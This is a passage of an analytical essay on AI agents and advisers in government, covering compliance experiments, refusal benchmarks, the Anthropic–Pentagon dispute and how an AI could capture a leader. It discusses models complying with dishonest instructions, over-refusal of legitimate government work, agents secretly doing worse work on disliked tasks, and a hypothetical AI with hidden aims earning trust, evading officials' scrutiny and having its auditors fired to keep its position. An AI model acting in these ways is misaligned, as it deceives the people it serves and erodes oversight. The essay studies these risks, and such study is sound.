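Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier (2025) combine the two sides' concerns in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They borrow an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a state too weak to keep order and one too strong for society to restrain. Very capable AI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state far more power to watch and control people. In their view, keeping government slow is also risky, because AI could strengthen companies and private groups so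 much that a government still processing paper forms loses its authority.

Bullock and his co-authors want institutions that combine AI with real human oversight. Staying in the corridor also requires those who check the government to speed up along with it. If an agency with AI agents issues ten times as many decisions and the appeals court has the same number of judges, each decision gets a tenth of the scrutiny. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, technical experts for the courts, and bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment. The office advised Congress on science until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it to save about $22 million a year.

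## Would AI officials refuse an order? Experiments and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

An AI agent in a government post could still refuse an order if its developer had trained it to. Researchers have begun to test how readily AI models refuse, but mostly with written requests for advice and games with stakes of a few cents, which are very different from the work of a ministry.

### Dice and taxes

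*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and machines respond to dishonest instructions. In the main game, a player sees ten rolls of a die and reports each one, earning as many cents as the number reported. An honest player earns 35 cents on average, while one who always reports a six gets 60. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to play on their behalf. They gave the instructions to 975 other people, who could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, and to GPT-4, a model from OpenAI.

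*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that people and machines nearly always followed honest instructions. When the person writing the instructions wanted as much cheating as possible, 42% of people complied, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In another game, players earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. When the person writing the instructions wanted to declare nothing, 26% of people complied, compared with 61% for the machine. The gap remained in the dice game when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines and gave machines those written for people, so the wording does not explain it.

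The human figures probably make officials look braver than they are. A participant who refused lost a small bonus, whereas a general who refused Yoon risked his career, and most of Yoon's senior commanders passed his orders on. The machine figures are dated because the researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3, which came out in 2023 or 2024.

If the gap between human and machine compliance is real, it grows with the number of participants a scheme needs. Suppose a fraud needs five people, each with an independent 42% chance of complying. The chance that all five comply is about 1%. For five machines, each with an independent 93% chance, it is about 70%. If the five machines are copies of one model and always respond alike, it is 93%.

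Köbis and colleagues also tried guardrails, in this case short messages against misconduct. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third was an explicit ban on misreporting. The ban worked best, and it worked better at the end of the user's message than in the operator's standing instructions to the model. GPT-4 was easier to restrain than the three newer models. A ministry that relied on such bans would have to foresee each kind of misconduct and add the bans to messages from the people it wanted to restrain. Software could add the bans automatically, but whoever controlled the software could switch it off.

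People also cheated more when they could be vague. When participants reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine an exact rule for each roll, about 75% were. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were. A leader could use such a dial to get what he wanted without having to say it, as Hitler did by hinting.

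### Requests for power

Helping someone seize power is far more serious than cheating at dice. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, with 576 requests for help in changing who holds power. It also included 192 comparison requests that shifted no power but that a cautious model might still refuse, such as a request for dark fiction.

| What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
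|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something that shifts no power (comparison) | 20.3% |

Models refused 13.8% of requests to help with a power grab against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society. Refusals of the comparison requests showed no such trend, so the models were probably responding to the danger of the power grab rather than to the mention of a large group.

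Even so, the models helped with more than half of the power grabs against a society. This is less alarming because the researchers left out requests that involved illegal or harmful means. An opposition party trying to win an election is also seeking power, and a model that refused to help it would be harmful. Nobody knows what the right refusal rate is, but it must be above zero and below 100%.

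The differences between models matter more than the average, because a leader who wants obedient staff can choose a model that rarely refuses. Across all four types of request, the most compliant model refused 1.3% of requests and the least compliant refused 35.2%.

Whether the user was a newcomer or already dominant had no clear effect on refusals for any one type of request. But when the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request. This might create some new friction in a ministry where agents hand work to one another, although an agent could avoid it by posing as a person.

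PowerBench measures advice, and its tests included no office work. An agent that processes licence applications will rarely be told that somebody wants to take power. It is more likely to get a new rule about which applications to reject. Each test also consisted of one message and one answer, so a user who kept asking might have got further. If every rewording had an independent 41.3% chance of refusal, only 7% of users would be refused three times in a row. A model with a settled objection would refuse all three times, as HEW would have kept refusing the training scheme in Oakland.

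The researchers also turned off reasoning, the text many models write to work through a problem before they answer. In a preliminary check on eight models, turning it on lowered the refusal rate, so the published figures may overstate how often models refuse in normal use.

### Rules that do not deserve obedience

An official sometimes has to decide whether a rule deserves to be followed. For *Blind Refusal* (2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar wrote 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help getting around a rule. The rule is fair in some cases, but in the others the user has a good reason to break it, for example because the rule is absurd or because whoever imposed it had no right to. One user is a journalist under authoritarian censorship.

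The researchers tested 18 versions of current models, which overall refused 75.4% of requests to get around a rule that did not deserve obedience. The models helped most often when the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, but only 32.9% of the time. They helped users break fair rules 4.2% of the time, so they could distinguish fair rules from those that did not deserve obedience to some extent. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience.

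The models had other reasons for some of these refusals, because over half of the cases required knowledge that could be dangerous in itself. In the remaining cases, the models still refused about 60% of the time. More permissive models were not necessarily better at distinguishing bad rules from good ones. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, helped with 58% of requests to get around bad rules, but also with a third of requests to get around good ones.

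The experiment tested the advice models give to people who live under a rule, and an official who enforces a rule is in a different position. But an AI consul with the same habits would probably have turned away the refugees for whom Chiune Sugihara signed visas. Models refuse many requests, but their refusals depend only loosely on who is in the right.

### What developers want their models to do

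In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a long description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. Like *AI-Enabled Coups*, it notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands" that could refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly.

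Anthropic wants Claude to object openly or decline to take part, but not to sabotage the work, secretly do it badly or, for now, report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. In Rosemary O'Leary's terms, Claude may dissent but may not be a guerrilla. These limits make Claude easier to correct when it is wrong, but they also make its refusals less useful when it is right, because a leader can quietly give the job to something else. Claude Ferguson stopped the trails in the Hoosier National Forest only after he took his objections to a court.

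A harder problem is that an agent may not see enough to know what it is part of. The South Korean unit that flew drones over the North did not know why it was flying them, and someone plotting a coup could likewise divide it into tasks that look harmless. No one elected Anthropic to decide what counts as legitimate. Its constitution covers only its general models, and governments may buy specialised ones.

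OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on ranking instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product, then those of the person using it. One of OpenAI's rules forbids using its models to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI also does not want a model to enforce the law on its own initiative. Ranking instructions is more predictable than asking a model to judge legitimacy, but it leaves many decisions to whoever deploys the model. A ministry that builds its own agents counts as the developer, so its instructions outrank those of the clerk or citizen who uses them.

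*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, proposes instead that developers build agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners order it, and argues that governments in particular should have to use such agents. It calls an agent that will break the law for its owner an "AI henchman". One advantage of using the law as the standard is that public institutions made it, rather than a company. Promising a pardon also wouldn't change what a law-following agent does. In the model of why aides refuse illegal orders, a promised pardon lowers q, the chance of punishment, but this agent would refuse because of its training, whatever the value of q.

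It is hard for an agent to decide what the law is, because it has to act immediately and courts can take years to rule. If it accepts the word of the government's lawyers, a leader needs only compliant lawyers to get an illegal order carried out. If it relies on its own reading, it will sometimes overrule an elected government on a point that reasonable judges dispute. Law-following agents would hardly restrain a ruler who makes law by decree. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) adds that lawmakers wrote today's laws without AI agents in mind, and that agents may come to help write the laws that govern them.

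Models also do not always behave as their developers intend. An agent in a government post could resist a minister's orders by quietly doing worse work on tasks it objected to. If it did so and nobody noticed, its c would be above zero and its p well below 1, despite its logs.

### The Pentagon's demand

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who may set limits on a government's use of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

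In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI. The department was pressing four leading developers to accept similar terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

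Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill. He also thought that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". This second argument is also an objection to law-following AI, because an agent that obeyed every current law might still help with surveillance that no legislature had considered.

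At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said no other supplier would ever have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

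The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

Anthropic's two restrictions were only promises in a contract. The Pentagon used a special version of Claude called Claude Gov, and Anthropic could not see how the military used it or block a forbidden use. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out. The refusal in this dispute came from the company, before anyone had given Claude an order.

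In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because they concerned dangerous diseases. Anthropic treated this as a fault and helped to fix it. An appeals court later noted that Claude's built-in limits had stopped government users' tasks more than once, as Stanciuc reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). A user may find it hard to tell whether a model has refused for a good reason or misjudged the request, much as a leader may struggle to tell whether officials are sabotaging an order or following procedure.

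### Two courts disagree

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, they had threatened to compel it to supply Claude. They had gone on negotiating with the company afterwards, and were still discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. But she also wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier, so Anthropic could refuse without this kind of punishment but had no right to keep the contract.

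Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a reasonable worry. The Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised concern that the software might stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

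Lin's ruling covered only one of the two labels. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that they did not matter. Anthropic had said it had no hidden switch for turning Claude off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges answered that the company reshapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions "trapped in amber".

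The two rulings are legally compatible, because the 2018 law defines a risk more broadly than the law Lin applied, but they differ on why the government acted. Lin thought it was retaliating against a critic, while the appeals court thought it was excluding a supplier that had refused an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at saboteurs, not at a company that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

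On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Case*).

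### Changing supplier

Without waiting for the courts to finish, the Pentagon began moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. In September its officials expected to complete the move by October, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). That was about a month past the 180-day limit, so replacing even software involves some delay, though far less than replacing an officer corps would. The Pentagon also had other suppliers available. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes its close relationships with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

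A leader needs only one supplier to agree, as with aides. If three suppliers remain and each has an independent 0.7 chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is about 66%. If the government punishes a fourth company and this lowers each of the three suppliers' chance of refusing to 0.4, the chance that at least one accepts rises to about 94%. Henderson was worried about this effect, which does not require the government to punish anyone else.

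A company's refusal does have some advantages over an official's. The refusal is public, the company can afford lawyers, and it can withhold its model from every office at once, which no single official can do. Such a refusal would badly disrupt a government that had already dismissed its human staff. This gives companies power over elected governments, which is a fair reason for a government to object to restrictions on lawful uses. It is also a reason for a leader to settle the matter in advance, while he still has time to change suppliers.

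A leader can also test AI agents privately before he needs them. A ministry could try an order on several models, reword it, and deploy whichever complied. Yoon could not have asked his colonels whether they would storm the National Assembly without risking that one would warn somebody. The ministry might not need a company's consent, because developers such as Meta have released models that anyone can download, and a government with competent engineers could retrain one until it stopped refusing.

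## How far would official resistance blunt an AI that influences a leader?

A government that retrained its AI agents until they never refused would lose much of the resistance that human staff provide. Most governments still run on people, though, so an AI that steered a president's decisions would need those people to carry them out. Nobody has documented an AI with its own aims gaining control over a leader, so we can only infer how well officials would resist one from how they have treated the orders of ordinary leaders.

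### Ten cases side by side

Here is one order or measure from each of the ten cases.

| Case | Hands needed | Could the leader see non-compliance? | Penalty for falling short | Clarity of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland jobs programme | 70 clearances | Yes | Loss of federal money | Clear on jobs, vague on terms | Under 100 of 3,000 jobs |
| Closing Guantánamo | The Pentagon and Congress, among others | Partly | Almost none | Clear, with a deadline | Still open eight years later |
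| Trump's order to remove Mueller | A few | Only by asking | Dismissal, which Trump did not use | Clear | Mueller stayed |
| Yoon's martial law | Commanders, soldiers and police | Yes, within hours | Punishment for disobeying, prison for obeying | Clear, though ministers later disputed it | Over in about six hours |
| US contracts under an opposing president | Over 15,000 officers, mostly acting alone | Barely | Little | Routine | Overruns 1.8 points higher on larger contracts |
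| Meat in Ryazan | Farms, shops and accountants | No, because of false reports | Loss of a job or bonus | Exact | About 60,000 of 150,000 tons |
| NKVD Order No. 00447 | A troika in each region | Yes | Severe for doing too little | Exact limits, vague targets | Five times the first limit on executions |
| Ghana's local building projects | Politicians, officials and contractors | Yes | Little | Clear | About a third never finished |
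| Removing Lisa Cook from the Fed | One signature, then the courts | Yes | Dismissal, which the courts blocked | Clear | Still in office 15 months later |
| AI agents in the Emirates | Every federal ministry | Depends on indicators that ministries help choose | A poor evaluation | Clear date, unclear percentage | No published share after seven months |

These cases are famous or unusually well measured, so they cannot show how often orders fail. They do suggest that officials' fear is a poor predictor of how they will carry out an order. Frightened officials faked the meat deliveries in Ryazan and shot far more people than Moscow had first allowed. In Seoul, officers with a great deal to lose still moved slowly enough for the Assembly to vote. Clear wording did not guarantee compliance either, since Obama's order to close Guantánamo set a deadline and the prison stayed open past it.

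The outcome depended more on whether one unwilling person could stop the order. HEW could block the Oakland training scheme because the scheme needed HEW's approval and nobody else could give it, while Don McGahn could only make Mueller's removal harder, since Trump could ask someone else. The outcome also depended on what officials needed to reach the target. A troika could meet a higher target by sentencing more people, and Ryazan's officials could write receipts for meat that did not exist, but a Ghanaian district could not finish a classroom without paying a builder.

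In most of these cases the leader knew less than the officials about why an order had stalled. Obama could see that the Guantánamo prison was still open, but he could not easily tell whether Pentagon officials were being cautious in good faith or stalling. An AI adviser could help a leader a lot in working out why an order had stalled, but it would help much less against a hostile Congress.

### How an AI might sit close to a leader

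Rozenshtein worries about software that carries the president's preferences into every office. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, thinks the bigger change would come from sending information up to a single AI adviser in the Oval Office. DiNapoli calls this adviser the Presidential Model and imagines John F. Kennedy consulting one during the Cuban missile crisis after hearing from his human advisers.

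In his sketch, the president would see one interface, the hub, while separate agents behind it read classified and unclassified data. The agents might mirror the cabinet, with one for the State Department and another for Defense, or divide the work by task, such as briefing, legal analysis and finding fault with plans. If the briefing agent invented a fact about an adversary, it might never reach the others, and an auditor could trace the mistake to its source.

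This design protects the president much better from a faulty agent than from a faulty hub. Everything he reads comes through the hub, so if the hub drops the Defense agent's warning, he won't see it.

Few laws would restrain such a model. Most rules on AI in the American government come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says the president need not follow. The Constitution would still limit surveillance, the law on presidential records would probably cover many of the model's prompts and answers, and Congress could refuse to fund a model that kept no logs. Nobody has settled whether a president may defer to a model so completely that he stops using his own judgement. Government lawyers have long held that only the president can decide whether to approve a bill, but a model could persuade him without breaking that rule.

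DiNapoli calls the model inevitable because company bosses and the president's own staff already use AI, and a president without it would fall behind them. He cites research by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would change a decision they had already planned if AI advised it, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. This is weak evidence about presidents, and it covers only what executives say they would do.

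A leader could also lose control gradually, without ever deciding to defer to a machine. Niu (2026) argues this in *The Chancellor Trap* from Chinese history, in which emperors kept the right to decide while the people who handled their documents gained the power to govern. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister so that he could rule alone, but this left him with far more documents than one man could read. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could reject the proposal, but then he had to work out an answer himself, so he usually accepted it.

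Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried urgent military messages came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. If a report of famine reached him after he had approved a campaign, it could not influence the campaign. Niu's earliest example is Zhao Gao, a Qin dynasty minister who showed the court a deer and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest became too afraid to contradict him.

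AI systems can now draft replies and choose which documents to summarise, and training can teach them to agree with the user. Each of these seems convenient, but checking them takes a long time. Suppose a president receives 40 drafts a day, and needs one minute to accept a draft or 30 to check it against the files. Checking them all would take 20 hours, compared with 40 minutes to accept them.

A flattering AI adviser tells a leader that his existing ideas are good. It leaves him badly informed but, unlike an adviser with aims of its own, does not steer him toward new ones. It might make capture easier, though, if he came to prefer its company to that of officials who argue with him.

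Niu also analyzed ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and found that as a country put more government services online, it became less likely to have any AI failure recorded in a public database. The main estimate, from 80 observations, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the version that passes it relies on six countries. Niu accepts that the data can't show whether these governments were safer or just disclosed fewer failures. The history is more persuasive than the statistics, although it shows only that this can happen, and the secretaries and eunuchs had human ambitions that an AI may not share.

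### Leaders who have asked an AI

The best-known case comes from a passage in Cortellessa's Time magazine profile of Trump, *What Trump Has Built* (2026), reprinted in Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026). Elon Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025, and Trump spent hours asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy. American forces were then attacking Venezuelan boats, and Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate.

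American forces seized Maduro the following month, and people did celebrate. Officials told Time that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". But The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump was already using force against Venezuela, and many people could have told him that Maduro was unpopular.

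The episode better illustrates how trust can grow. Grok gave an answer that suited a plan Trump was considering, and events then seemed to prove it right. An AI with hidden aims could earn trust the same way, by giving good advice on everything unrelated to those aims.

On 28 October 2026 two senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump that the law requires him to keep any such prompts and answers. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves every record the law requires. Raskin and Garcia also warned that a chatbot's owner can change what it tells a president (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They pointed out that Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 after Musk had it adjusted to be less "politically correct", and that Musk has large business interests in China, an ally of Maduro. An owner who wants something from a president is a more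 immediate danger than an AI with its own aims, and officials receiving the president's orders probably couldn't tell which of the two was behind them.

Other leaders have described much milder uses. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French tool for a "second opinion", including whether his government should do the complete opposite of what it planned. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that other members of his cabinet also used AI. In November 2026 Downing Street admitted that an aide had asked ChatGPT for comments on a draft speech before the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke in Cardiff. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) reports that the government said it did not use the suggestions. Such uses are probably far more common than public reports suggest, because leaders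 have little reason to mention them.

Bad AI advice has also nearly caused a military confrontation. Earlier in 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The report was wrong, and its author had used AI to help prepare it, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relies on CNN's four anonymous sources. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation.

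This may be the closest thing on record to friction stopping harmful AI advice. Preparing the interception took time, which gave people a chance to look again. But they were checking a fact about a ship's cargo, while an AI advising a leader would often recommend judgements that are harder to check. Checks can also fail completely. The Democrats' letter cites a Bloomberg report that partly blamed "overreliance" on AI for an American strike on an Iranian school, which killed at least 123 children.

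### Which orders officials could stop

How much officials could do about a captured leader would depend on what she ordered.

| Kind of order | Examples | Hands needed | Effect of involving more officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programme | Public works, a new agency | Dozens | Makes success less likely |
| A single act | A dismissal, a pardon, a veto, calling off an operation | One to three | Few are involved |
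| A vague signal | A wish that somebody would deal with a critic | Any one of many | Makes action more likely |

If each person independently has a 0.9 chance of going along, an order that needs three people has a 0.73 chance of succeeding, and one that needs 70 has a chance below 0.001. If the leader's staff ask once more after every refusal, these figures rise to 0.97 and 0.49. Persistence therefore narrows the gap, but the order that needs 70 people is still only about half as likely to succeed as the one that needs three.

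A leader can take some actions with hardly any help from officials. Trump pardoned or freed about 1,500 people on his first day back in office, and fired Erika McEntarfer within hours of the release of employment figures that annoyed him. A veto leaves officials with nothing to carry out. Cook's case shows that a statute protecting an official from dismissal can turn a quick firing into a long lawsuit, but few officials now have that protection.

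Because projects need many people's cooperation, a captured leader is also very good at blocking them. When a project can't go ahead without her consent, she can stop it by refusing. An AI trying to prevent a law restricting AI would need only a president's veto, which doesn't depend on the bureaucracy, unless two-thirds of both houses of Congress voted to override it.

When a leader only hints at what she wants, a larger bureaucracy makes it more likely that someone will act on the hint. Suppose she tells 50 officials that she would be pleased if a certain critic stopped causing trouble, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of ignoring her. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%. The other officials have no order to refuse. Hitler's regional bosses in Poland needed little more than a general goal and the knowledge that he would approve to act.

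An AI trying to keep or strengthen its position would probably find single acts the most useful, such as persuading a leader to renew its contract or fire the official who audits it. It would have much more trouble using a leader to reorganise an army or build a new industry, because those jobs need thousands of people and usually take several years. This limits how quickly an AI could change a country through its leader, even if she accepted everything it told her.

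### What officials might notice

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists reasons why human subordinates resist a president. Officials have their own careers and moral views, as well as legal reasons to refuse an unlawful order. They also leak, and without officials and soldiers who spoke up, the public might never have learned of the My Lai massacre or the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

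The same kinds of resistance would work against a leader captured by an AI. Officials often ask for reasons, as Colonel Kim did when the army could not explain its helicopter flight. A leader who had adopted an AI's advice without understanding it might not be able to answer. Delay would give officials time to talk to each other and notice that an order was out of character for the leader. A plainly illegal order would meet the resistance that Mueller found among Trump's aides.

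But an AI could answer many of these questions better than the leader could. If a colonel asked why the helicopters had to fly, the AI could give a detailed, plausible reason in seconds.

Officials can react only to what an order says and how it looks. Suppose they stop 80% of harmful orders that look strange and 10% of those that look ordinary. If half of a captured leader's harmful orders look strange, officials stop 45% of them. If only 5% look strange, they stop 13.5%, although they are just as vigilant as before:

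(0.05 × 0.8) + (0.95 × 0.1) = 0.135

An AI adviser could learn to choose ordinary-looking orders by watching which orders were carried out. The AI adviser to the Emirati cabinet already checks whether ministries carry out decisions, so an adviser in that position would get this information as part of its job. But an adviser that kept to ordinary-looking orders would have to give up any aim it could not pursue through them.

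The AI could also recommend replacing officials who say no. Each dismissal is a single act, so a leader can remove these officials one at a time and then launch the programme they would have blocked. In the United States this became easier in June 2026, when about 8,000 career employees lost their job protection. The replacements may be less competent, as Bednar's research on weak agencies suggests, but that matters little if the leader's aim is to stop an agency from working.

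An AI adviser could also choose among proposals that officials already want. American agencies write nearly half of executive orders. If ten departments each send the president five proposals and she has time for only ten, an adviser that ranks all 50 can favour the ones that suit it. Each order would then have a department eager to carry it out.

Officials would find it hardest to resist an AI that advised the leader to do nothing. An official who thinks a warning deserves a response can send it again or leak it, but she has no order to slow-walk. The Tang eunuchs could cause the same inaction by leaving a report at the bottom of the pile.

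Friction would also make mistakes harder to undo. Suppose a leader realises after six months that her AI adviser has misled her. Dismissing an agency's experts took only three people, but rebuilding the agency needs new money, new hiring rules, many recruits and perhaps 30 approvals. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the dismissal had a 73% chance of going through, while the rebuilding has about a 4% chance on the first attempt. Removing the adviser could also be slow, since even the Pentagon expected to miss its own deadline for removing Claude.

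Officials would therefore probably protect a country quite well against an AI whose advice was illegal, bizarre or very ambitious, but much less well against one whose advice was lawful, sounded sensible and needed few people to carry it out.

### When the adviser and the officials use the same model

So far the officials have been human, but a government might use AI both in giving orders and in carrying them out. In a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein calls the model that would predict the president's wishes an "oracle", and thinks a narrow version would already be easy to build. For example, a government could run every asylum application through a model and centrally adjust how strict its scores are.

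In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubts that the American government is competent enough to build a full version within three to five years. He also thinks a well-informed president might prefer several oracles, some trained on expert officials he trusts. That would bring back some variety, but if all the oracles were versions of one underlying model, they could still share its faults.

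A human official who reviews an order has different knowledge from the adviser who suggested it, and usually different interests, but a copy of an AI adviser shares both. Suppose five people review a harmful order and each has an independent 30% chance of spotting the problem. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If the reviewers are instead five copies of one model that always respond alike, the chance is 30%. If the adviser is also a copy of that model, the chance could be close to zero, because the reviewers would tend to find its reasoning convincing. The leader could still reasonably feel reassured by their five approvals.

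Two different models from one company would be somewhat safer, but they might share much of their training, and the company could change both at once. A chatbot that the American government launched on 29 September 2026 shows how quickly a central system can change. It first contradicted Trump's claim that he won the 2020 election. Within about two days it had stopped answering certain political questions, though it still corrected some of his other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Human press officers would have taken longer to make the same change, and one of them might have complained to a reporter.

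Using one model throughout a government could also benefit the public. If the model reliably refused illegal orders, it would refuse them in every office, and the leader's AI adviser would be less likely to suggest them. But a fault in the model's judgement would affect the advice, the review and possibly the report to the leader on how well the policy was working.

Buying the adviser and the reviewers from different companies would reduce this risk, though rival models can make the same mistakes. Niu proposes "auditable friction", which means deliberate delays and records that outsiders can inspect. Officials would have to look at the evidence before approving an important decision. The system would log the documents it found but left out, and would attach an argument against its own recommendation. That argument would be more useful if a different model or a person wrote it.

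O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which kinds of friction are worth keeping. Adding checks seems more useful for single acts that currently need hardly anyone, such as dismissing an auditor, than for a jobs programme that already needs 70 clearances. Congress could require notice and a stated reason for some dismissals, as it did for Fed governors, although the Supreme Court now allows this for very few offices. It could not do the same for pardons and vetoes, because the Constitution gives those powers to the president alone.
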